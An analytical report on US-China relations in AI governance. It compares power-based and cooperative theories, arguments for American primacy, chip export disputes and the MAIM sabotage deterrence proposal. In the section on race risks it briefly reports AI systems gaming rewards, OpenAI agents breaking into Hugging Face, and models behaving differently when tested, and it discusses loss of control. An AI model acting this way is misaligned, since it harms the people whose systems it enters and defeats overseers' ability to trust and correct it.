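# Power-based and cooperative approaches to US-China relations in AI governance

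## The dispute and the ideas behind it

The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and governments, laboratories and scholars disagree about how the two countries should deal with each other over the technology. On 19 November 2026 both presidents set out their positions during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China. Donald Trump told the leaders that AI had "some bad elements" and called for care in managing them, but he rejected international regulation in any form, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi Jinping met Trump later that day and called on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*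 (2026). The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain or when they would apply.

These statements reflect two views. On the power-based view, what the United States and China do about AI depends, or should depend, on their relative strength, meaning who leads and who can coerce whom. On the cooperative view, rivals can and should limit shared dangers through agreements and institutions because, as a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues, no country is immune to AI's risks. Both governments mix the two views. At the news conference where he promised guardrails, Trump also said that the United States was first in the AI race, China second, and that "there really is no third place", as reported in the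 Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he’ll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). Xi asks for coordination while his ministries fight American limits on chips. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, said he thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly and keep its technological advantage. Much of the dispute is about whether a state can do both.

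### The technology and the actors

Much of the argument concerns systems that may not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. Some experts reserve the term for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, according to the survey of expert opinion in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025).

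The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" differently. According to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Trump suggested at the United Nations on 22 September 2026 renaming AI in general "superintelligence", or SI, because "artificial" makes it sound unreal. So when he says "Whoever wins SI wins", a line that Global Times took from CBS News, he is making a claim about leadership in AI and need not believe that machines far beyond human ability are close.

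Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Large data centres house these chips and supply them with electricity and cooling. Governments can restrict chips because they are physical goods and few companies can make the best ones. Export controls are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad, here mainly AI chips and the machines that make them. The US government has applied them to China's AI industry since October 2022. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it issued new rules against remote access, in which a customer uses advanced chips over a network without owning them.

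The dispute involves companies as well as the two governments, and American officials disagree among themselves. KJZZ reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading American systems, and the federal government relies largely on voluntary commitments and national security measures. Chinese firms work under closer state direction. According to the Daily Jagran (2026), they emphasise wide adoption, industrial use and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and adapt them. This contrast between American and Chinese firms is slightly oversimplified, since Amadori and colleagues count the Chinese company Alibaba among the firms that openly aim for superintelligence.

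Other countries also have a stake in the dispute. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India, Britain and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Xi has courted developing countries by offering open-source AI and help building their own capacity. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told the APEC meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

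### What anarchy does to two rivals

Scholars of international relations start from the idea of anarchy, by which they mean that no authority above states can enforce agreements between them, not that the world is in chaos. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but if China or the United States breaks a promise about AI, the other cannot turn to a court with the power to make it comply.

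Robert Jervis worked out one consequence in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. Suppose an American company builds an enormous data centre in Texas, and the US government welcomes it mainly because it does not want to depend on anyone else's AI. Officials in Beijing can observe the large number of chips but not the motive. Because the chips might train a model for cyberattacks or weapons design, the prudent response is to build a data centre of their own. Officials in Washington then take the Chinese site as proof of a race. Both governments wanted only safety, but they have spent a fortune and neither country is safer.

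Jervis thought the dilemma was less severe when defence is easier than attack, and when observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress is easy to recognise as defensive because it cannot be moved into another country's territory. A data centre is much harder to classify, because the same chips can be used for drug research or for breaking into foreign networks. Whether advanced AI will favour the attacker is unsettled. Some experts expect it to give the first state that has it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. An official who believes this will see the Texas site as an emergency, while one who expects AI mainly to raise productivity will see it as a commercial building.

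The dilemma has already appeared in a milder form. R. David Edelman, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, recalls a time when serious defence officials in both capitals were nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI in or near the command of its nuclear weapons, even though most people in the field knew that AI was then brittle. In November 2024 the two presidents pledged that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Edelman gives unofficial talks among experts much of the credit for sustaining the effort. The pledge is encouraging, but Patricia Kim, in the same collection, warns that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric. The pledge itself is limited evidence of how either country's forces operate.

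### Realists and their critics

Realists argue that anarchy forces states to look after themselves. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the distribution of power pushes very different governments to act in similar ways, arming themselves or finding allies to balance a stronger state. A follower of Waltz would expect Beijing to respond to the Texas data centre by building up its own chip industry, whoever was in charge in China. John Mearsheimer goes further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that because no state can be sure of another's intentions, and intentions can change, great powers do best to gain as much power as they can and stop others from matching them. By that reasoning, Washington should build the data centre and also deny Beijing the chips it would need for one.

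Waltz thought that a state that seeks too much power tends to drive others to resist it, so two realists can disagree about the same export control. Ryan Hass, another Brookings contributor, offers some evidence for Waltz's side. He argues that the October 2022 controls increased the scale and speed of China's campaign for technological self-reliance. He also concedes that the campaign began long before the controls, so it is unclear how much of it they caused.

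Realists doubt, too, that a state judges a deal only by its absolute gains, meaning what it gains in itself. It also looks at relative gains, what it gains compared with its rival. Joseph Grieco put the point as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k measures how much the state minds a gap between the two. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sale of American chips for a data centre in China is worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 0, the United States values the sale at 3 and goes ahead. If k is 1, the value falls to 1, and it still goes ahead. If k is 2, the value is −1, and it turns down the sale even though the sale would have made it richer.

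Trump's remarks after Shenzhen follow this arithmetic fairly closely. KJZZ reported that he wanted China to get only older chips and would have accepted selling none, but that he added China would then make its own. That last point concerns W. Refusing to sell does not hold the rival's payoff at zero, so the case for refusing depends on how good the Chinese substitute is and how soon it arrives.

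Much therefore depends on k, which varies with circumstances. Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that states worry much more about gaps in gains when a rival could turn a lead into a successful use of force. Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), found that this worry is strongest between two states and weakens as more states join. AI looks like a hard case on both counts, at least to people who expect a decisive military lead and see only two serious contenders. Cooperation gets easier if either belief is wrong.

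Robert Keohane accepted most of the realists' premises but reached a more hopeful conclusion. In *After Hegemony* (1984), a founding text of liberal institutionalism, he argued that self-interested states under anarchy still have reason to build institutions, even ones with no power to punish. Institutions supply information about what others are doing and make later agreements easier to reach. They also keep states dealing with one another long enough that a reputation for honesty is worth having. In the case of the data centre, an institutionalist might propose that each government register sites above a certain size and admit inspectors, so that Beijing would not have to guess. The channel for urgent messages about AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September 2026 is a very modest institution of this type. Grieco replied that such institutions address the fear of cheating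 but not the fear that one state will gain more than the other. Inspectors might confirm that both countries were complying fully with a treaty while one of them pulled steadily ahead.

In his 1992 article *Anarchy is What States Make of It*, Alexander Wendt challenged a premise that realists and institutionalists share. He argued that the lack of a world government does not by itself make states enemies, and that they learn whom to fear from how they treat each other. American military power, for example, has a different meaning for Canada than for Cuba. Similarly, a giant data centre in China alarms Washington, while an identical one in Britain does not. Hass makes a related point about AI, writing that if the two leaders see it solely as a race, each country will come to view every action by the other as a challenge and a threat.

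A realist could answer Wendt with an example from the Shenzhen summit. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. But Trump has two years left in the White House, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* observed, and the data centres will outlast his presidency.

### Describing power and recommending it

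Power analysis can describe how states behave or recommend how they should behave, and people who write about AI often slip from one to the other. As description, it can explain why Washington restricts chips or predict that Beijing will build its own. Waltz described the pressures on states and denied that he had a theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer both describes how states behave and tells them to follow his theory, because he thinks it shows the best way to survive. This advice would be pointless if states always followed it anyway, but he grants that they sometimes ignore the logic of power and suffer for it.

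The recommendation follows from the realist description only if one also assumes that a state that holds back from the contest ends up worse off than one that competes. Someone can accept the description and reject that assumption. A historian, for example, can explain why two states armed against each other before a war without thinking they were wise to do so.

In Beijing in May 2026, Xi used a power-based description to plead for cooperation. According to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026), he asked whether China and the United States could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's name for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The plea also serves China's interests, since a rising power has much to gain if the ruling one stops trying to hold it back.

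For AI, the further premise depends heavily on what one expects of the technology. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in the dominance doctrine think that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep it under control and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect equally fast progress and equally strong systems, but they think AI systems will act against their developers' intentions in ways that humans cannot stop or correct. Believers in the replacement doctrine, a looser group, expect machines to take over much human work, but they don't expect a weapon that defeats all rivals or human extinction.

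If the dominance doctrine is right, coming second is the worst outcome, which supports advice to compete. If the extinction doctrine is right, that advice is bad even for the stronger state, because the winner never benefits from its lead. Under the replacement doctrine, a lead brings money and influence, which states have often managed to bargain over. Amadori and colleagues admit that the doctrines overlap and that many experts hedge. Governments may well hedge too. A government that takes both dominance and loss of control seriously has reason to want a lead but also to fear the speed needed to keep it.

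Four positions have grown out of these ideas. Advocates of American primacy want the United States to keep the largest lead it can and to bargain, if at all, from a position of strength. Advocates of deterrence want each power to be able to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, so that none dares to try. Advocates of cooperation between rivals argue that some dangers threaten both countries regardless of which is ahead, and that limited agreements can reduce those dangers without trust or friendship. Advocates of an international order want rules or institutions that extend beyond the two powers, though they disagree about who should write the rules.

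The disagreements among them come down to a handful of questions:

- Are the United States and China both racing to superintelligence, or are they pursuing different things?
- When does restraint serve a state's own interest, given that its rival may not return it?
- What have the two governments agreed so far, and which promises could each of them check?
- Do costs and technology force control over advanced AI into few hands, or do governments put it there?

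## The case for keeping the United States ahead

Advocates of American primacy fear that a state which falls behind in AI may never catch up. The best-known of them also think that AI could escape human control, and they see an American lead as protection against that danger too. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI may give the first state to have it a decisive strategic advantage.
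2. Someone will build it, whatever the United States does.
3. The character of the leading state matters, because a dictatorship would put such power to worse use than a democracy.
4. A large lead gives the leader time to make the technology safe.
5. Therefore the United States should lead, and should slow its rival.

Leopold Aschenbrenner stated nearly all of this in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he published in June 2024 after OpenAI fired him. He also had a financial interest in the subject. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies for similar reasons.

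US government bodies took up the theme soon afterwards. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote and oppose this recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. In July 2025, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan under the tagline "Winning the Race".

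### From a technological lead to dominance

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had months to dig in. He puts the American-led coalition's weapons and sensors 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

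He expects superintelligence to open a gap of that size very quickly. With billions of automated scientists and engineers, a country might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a country two years ahead in AI would be about as far ahead in weapons as the coalition was in 1991. He thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough.

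The lead would also tend to grow. Amadori and colleagues explain that, on this view, once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the state with the best systems also has the best researchers and pulls further ahead. Shortages of chips or energy might slow it down, but it could use its AI to design better chips. Aschenbrenner thinks even nuclear weapons would not protect the state that fell behind. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

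The Gulf War comparison makes this look easier than it would be. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained with them for years, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A lead in AI would begin as a set of designs in a data centre. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner's answer is robot factories, but this makes his first forecast depend on a second. Rendall and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

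Nobody can settle in advance whether AI will give a decisive advantage, but the premise is only that it may. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing its nuclear deterrent would be enough to change a defence ministry's plans.

### Who would build it, and what they would do with it

Amodei described the transition to very powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). If that is right, an American decision not to build superintelligence would only change who has it first. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that could be China. He rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China had a clear path to catching up by outbuilding the United States and stealing American algorithms.

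He gave some reasons for taking this seriously. A Chinese-made Huawei chip seemed to be only two to three times worse for its price than an equivalent Nvidia chip, and making chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Electricity was likely to be a tighter limit than chips, and in ten years China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought a well-placed spy could pass on the key ideas behind the algorithms in an hour's phone call.

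More recent figures look better for the United States. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that, as of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had about 15 percent. Yurieva's *Who moves next in the global AI race?* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warns that the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. Neither comparison addresses Aschenbrenner's worry about theft. If China can copy whatever American laboratories discover, outspending China on research does not keep the United States ahead, which is why his most urgent advice was to secure the laboratories.

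His forecast was also conditional, describing what China would do "if and when" its leaders woke up to AGI. This report later considers whether they have, but the argument for primacy requires only a serious chance that they will.

Aschenbrenner cares who wins because he thinks superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or join a coup. Robotic forces could obey one person perfectly, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends and bases his case on its record, including the detention of a million Uyghurs and the crushing of freedom in Hong Kong. Since nobody knows which values are right, he wants to preserve systems that can correct their own mistakes, and he says this preference for democracy does not depend on Americans having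 better values.

That is a good argument for checks on power, but it supports American leadership only as long as the checks hold in America. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Current Affairs ridicules the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, given what the present American government has done with its power. Amodei now shares part of this worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he wants new legal safeguards inside democracies. Defenders of American primacy can accept all of this and still prefer a flawed democracy with courts and elections to a one-party state, but they then have to care about American institutions as much as about the American lead.

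### What the lead is for

The fourth premise adds safety to what has so far been an argument about power. Aschenbrenner expects extreme risks while AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and he thinks their developers may need to stop for six months at a critical moment, or to shift a large share of their compute from making systems more capable to making them controllable. A country two years ahead of its rival can use part of its lead for this, which he calls "cashing in", but a country only two months ahead will be afraid to pause at all.

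He has little hope for a treaty that would let both sides slow down. He thinks Cold War arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more gained a country very little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated would win outright. He would rather have the United States win first and bargain afterwards. Once its victory was certain, the United States would promise China not to interfere in its affairs and offer it a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

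Amodei's "entente strategy", set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives a larger role to allies. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would then use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and offer a share of AI's benefits to any that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest. Amodei wrote that the result might at best be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He presented the strategy as his current guess at the best approach and said it would be very difficult.

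The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the whole plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that it was against American security interests regardless of one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and reported that some people in and around Washington privately called it "crush China".

### Denying AI to China or selling it to the world

People who agree that the United States should lead disagree about what to do with its chips. Some want to deny China the inputs to AGI. Others want to sell American chips and models as widely as possible, so that the rest of the world, and perhaps China too, comes to depend on them.

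Advocates of keeping the United States ahead disagree about exports because they mean different things by winning. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) compares one idea of the race to building nuclear weapons and the other to securing oil. Those who expect a war fought with AI want to guard the best systems closely and worry that chips sold to third countries will end up in China. Those who expect AI to be the central resource of the world economy want customers, and think the United States loses money and influence whenever the government forbids a sale.

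The argument intensified in 2025 over the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. The Commerce Department had blocked its sale to China, but the administration allowed it again after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the split that followed. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Technology executives and David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, supported it because they regarded ineffective controls as lost earnings. Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips, data storage and AI models that work together.

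The remark caused offense in Beijing, where talk of foreigners causing addiction recalls the opium trade. Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later, according to Phenomenal World, the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. A policy of keeping China dependent on American chips works only if China is willing to buy them, and it may not be. A later section considers whether denying China the chips works any better.

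According to Phenomenal World, the AI Action Plan contains policies meant to keep adversaries from using American innovations for their own ends, and others meant to export American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". These aims are compatible as long as China is outside the alliance, since the United States can refuse chips to China and still sell them to India. The dispute is over sales to China itself, and over how much risk of smuggling to accept when selling to other countries.

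Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is the main attempt to combine the two. Its members cooperate on semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and computing infrastructure. Yurieva writes that it had 24 signatories by June 2026, when the European Union also decided to join. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended it to the Senate by saying that American leadership "is not permanent". Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, was blunter about its purpose. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve Pax Silica Through AI* quotes him as wanting to "block" China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building and buying infrastructure abroad.

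The case for such a coalition is also economic. China has a protected home market and enormous factories, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that the United States cannot match this scale alone. A shared market among allies would give their firms enough customers to bring down costs. A sympathetic commentary, Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon*, argues that democracies should also supply the world with AI that helps individuals, such as tutors for neglected students and encrypted channels for dissidents. It warns that the coalition could damage confidence in American leadership if its signature projects are never built.

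### Adoption against invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a way to judge between these policies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that great powers gain more from adopting a major technology broadly than from inventing it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which are useful in almost every industry. These raise a country's productivity only as thousands of ordinary firms learn to use them, which takes decades. The countries that do this best have many competent engineers, but not necessarily the most brilliant inventors.

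His cases contradict the usual view that breakthroughs decide which country leads. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and mass production through its factories and trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States stayed ahead, contrary to what many Americans expected, because its firms used computers in a wider range of industries and its universities trained far more people who could program them.

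If AI is like electricity, being first by six months matters little, and a crash programme to invent AGI has the wrong goal. Ding's theory therefore favours spreading AI over hoarding it. But it only partly supports the export policy, because a country becomes powerful by adopting AI itself. Selling chips to Brazil earns money for Nvidia but does not help factories in Ohio adopt AI. Selling good chips to Chinese firms might even strengthen China by speeding up adoption there. The theory most directly supports training workers and helping ordinary American companies use existing AI. China's emphasis on cheap, practical applications looks sensible by this theory.

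The theory has a limit, because AI systems may be able to take over AI research, whereas electricity could not design better power stations. If they do, the inventor's lead may grow faster than anyone else can adopt the technology, and Segal thinks the leading powers would then get too far ahead for the rest to catch up. The choice between denial and export therefore depends on the first premise. An explosive improvement in AI would be a reason to worry about the frontier rather than the engineers, who would matter more over decades of gradual adoption.

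AI Frontiers adds that the gap between the best models and those anyone can download matters. In mid-2025 it estimated the gap at roughly half a year. The smaller the gap, the less a government gains by restricting access to its best systems.

### Three ways a race could go wrong

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to build superintelligence is dangerous for the United States, which might lose the race, start a war, or win with a system that nobody can control. They do not deny that superintelligence could be decisive.

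They think China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, but may feel compelled to try if Washington insists that a race is under way. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30 percent chance China would make a serious attempt if left alone, and that the United States would beat it four times out of five. The chance of a Chinese victory is then 6 percent. If a crash programme improves the American odds to nine in ten but makes a Chinese attempt certain, the chance of a Chinese victory rises to 10 percent. But if China was going to compete anyway, the same programme cuts that chance from 20 percent to 10. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what China would do otherwise.

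A race would raise the danger of war partly by pushing both countries to automate more of their military decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis. It would also make their relative strength hard to judge, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles. If one side had secretly broken into the other's networks, both might enter a confrontation expecting to win. And a state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might attack while it still could.

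Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons to doubt that last possibility. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not work, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and the two countries might fight in any case over Taiwan, which supplies much of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner shares their concern. His strategy is most dangerous when it is about to succeed, and he wrote that the incentives for a first strike would at first be "tremendous" because each side would know that it had limited time to disable the other's data centres.

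Rendall and colleagues think loss of control is the risk that students of international relations have most neglected. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so whoever takes less care has an advantage in a race. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice a mistake. As evidence that loss of control is a real risk, they cite current systems that knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They also cite systems that can tell when humans are testing them and sometimes behave differently when they are.

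Such incidents show that developers do not fully control their current systems, but not that a superintelligence would try to seize power. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be very confident either way. But advocates of primacy cannot easily call the danger remote, since both Aschenbrenner and Amodei take it seriously. The dispute is over whether a lead reduces the danger or increases it.

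### Whether a lead would buy safety

A lead in AI improves safety only if someone chooses to use it for that purpose. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would. It has said it intends to pursue global dominance in AI, and in their view it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what humans want. They point out that it has argued against regulation by citing the risk of losing ground to competitors, and that in early 2025 it set out to dismiss federal employees still on probation, a group that included most of those working on AI.

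The record since then is more mixed. In June 2026, Amodei credited the administration with an executive order that moved towards giving government a greater role in AI, though he asked for much more.

Even a more cautious president would have difficulty using the lead to pause. Aschenbrenner's argument concerns a national lead, but companies develop the systems. If Google is two months behind OpenAI, a two-year lead over China gives OpenAI no room to pause unless the government makes both companies stop. The government would also need to know how large the lead was. If officials could not tell whether China was two years or two months behind, they would find it hard to give up six months of the lead, and their uncertainty would be greatest when AI was improving fastest.

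A defender of primacy might reply that these are arguments for better policy at home. A lead gives a country the option of slowing down, which it might not otherwise have, even if it fails to use it. Congress could commit the country in advance to using it. Amodei has proposed that independent experts test every model above a certain level of compute for dangers including loss of control, and that the government have the power to block the release of those that fail. In September 2026 he went further and called on the industry to slow its pace. But the testing proposal has not become law. Until something like it does, the claim that an American lead will make AI safer depends on the hope that American politics will produce such rules.

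### How China would be brought to terms

Aschenbrenner compares his proposed settlement to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up the bomb. The comparison works reasonably well for small states but badly for the main rival. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and in 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb. The two countries negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together, after both had built large arsenals.

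Rendall and colleagues think that if China refused, the plan could end with Washington either intimidating Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarming and overthrowing the Chinese government with acceptable losses. Both scenarios assume that China had not responded while the United States pulled ahead.

A bargain would be better for everyone, but China would have trouble believing an American promise of non-interference. Chinese leaders would hope to close the American lead while it was still small, and once it became decisive, only American goodwill would keep the promise in force. They might also have read *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Amodei hopes that uncensored AI will help people undermine repressive governments, and imagines giving every dissident a superhuman adviser that dictators could not block. Many readers will find that prospect attractive, but it gives the Chinese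 Communist Party a reason to fear an American victory even if Washington promises to leave China alone.

The United States could make its offer more credible by extending it sooner, while China still had some power to enforce the terms, or by placing part of the technology under joint control. Either step would require the United States to give up some of the superiority that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate.

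### The danger of coming second

None of these objections removes the original worry that if the United States holds back and China does not, a government with no elections and no free press might control the most powerful technology ever made, perhaps permanently. Rendall and colleagues call Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but they think extinction would be worse and that racing makes it more likely. Someone who thinks AI will probably remain under human control, but who expects China to compete hard whatever the United States does, can weigh the same dangers and favor US primacy.

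The two sides are also closer on practical policy than their language suggests. Rendall and colleagues ask the United States to put safety first and share what it learns, but not to fall behind. They point to the Cold War, when it shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States could publish methods for controlling AI and still keep its most capable models to itself.

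Advocates of the two approaches disagree more sharply over measures meant to hold China back, and over a national programme with the declared aim of reaching AGI first. China would almost certainly see both as hostile. By contrast, better security at American laboratories, which Aschenbrenner considered the most urgent task, protects an existing lead against theft without threatening anyone except those planning to steal.

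## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Aschenbrenner expected the temptation to strike first to be greatest when an American bid for superintelligence was about to succeed. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) start from the same danger but draw the opposite conclusion, that neither power should make such a bid because the other would sabotage it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

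This is still an argument from power. Each government would hold back because its own AI projects were open to attack, so the United States would not need to trust China or stop competing with it.

### How the threat would work

Suppose an American company sets thousands of AI systems to work designing their own successors, with almost no human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it the most plausible path to superintelligence. If Chinese intelligence found out, leaders in Beijing would have reason to fear both an American decisive strategic advantage and a loss of control that could destroy China along with everyone else. They would have little reason to trust American assurances.

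So China threatens to disable the project. The threat rests on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives Washington a chance to back down and shows that Beijing is prepared to go further. If Washington foresees this, it does not start the project. Washington can make the same threat against a Chinese project, so neither country gets superintelligence alone.

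The threat is currently plausible because large AI projects are hard to protect. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from research.

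Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the original paper blurs whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it is partly each. They think states would try to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project whatever anyone recommended, so they regard many objections to MAIM, such as the danger of attacking on bad intelligence, as objections to building superintelligence at all. To make the sabotage less chaotic, they want governments to discuss in advance which projects would provoke a response, agree on the steps of the escalation ladder, and let each other inspect data centres.

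This defence works only if states would sabotage rival AI projects by default. They would certainly spy on a rival's laboratories, but it is less clear that they would attack them. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress. Perhaps no project has come close enough to superintelligence to justify them, or perhaps governments do not see AI in the way the theory requires.

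Critics and supporters also disagree about who the aggressor would be. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion lies in seeking total dominance, and that a state which threatens to stop this is defending itself. Their reply is persuasive when the project is a bid for dominance. But outsiders often cannot tell what a data centre is for, and the United States could see an unprovoked act of war in a Chinese attack that China considered self-defence.

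### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

MAIM is meant to deter great powers, which have much to lose. It would not deter a terrorist group with no data centres, so Hendrycks and colleagues add nonproliferation to the strategy to keep dangerous AI away from such groups. They worry most about AI that could help people design a deadly virus or attack power grids and water supplies. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Laboratories would protect their models' weights, the trained parameters, from theft and build safeguards into the models against malicious users. Beijing has as much reason as Washington to want this, since an engineered pandemic would threaten both countries.

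The third part, competitiveness, is the most conventional. The United States would make more of its own AI chips, because a war over Taiwan could cut off its main supply. It would also secure its supply of drones, bring AI into its armed forces and economy, and write laws for AI systems that act on their own. The strategy rules out a sudden bid for superintelligence but leaves countries much room to compete by using AI to grow richer and stronger.

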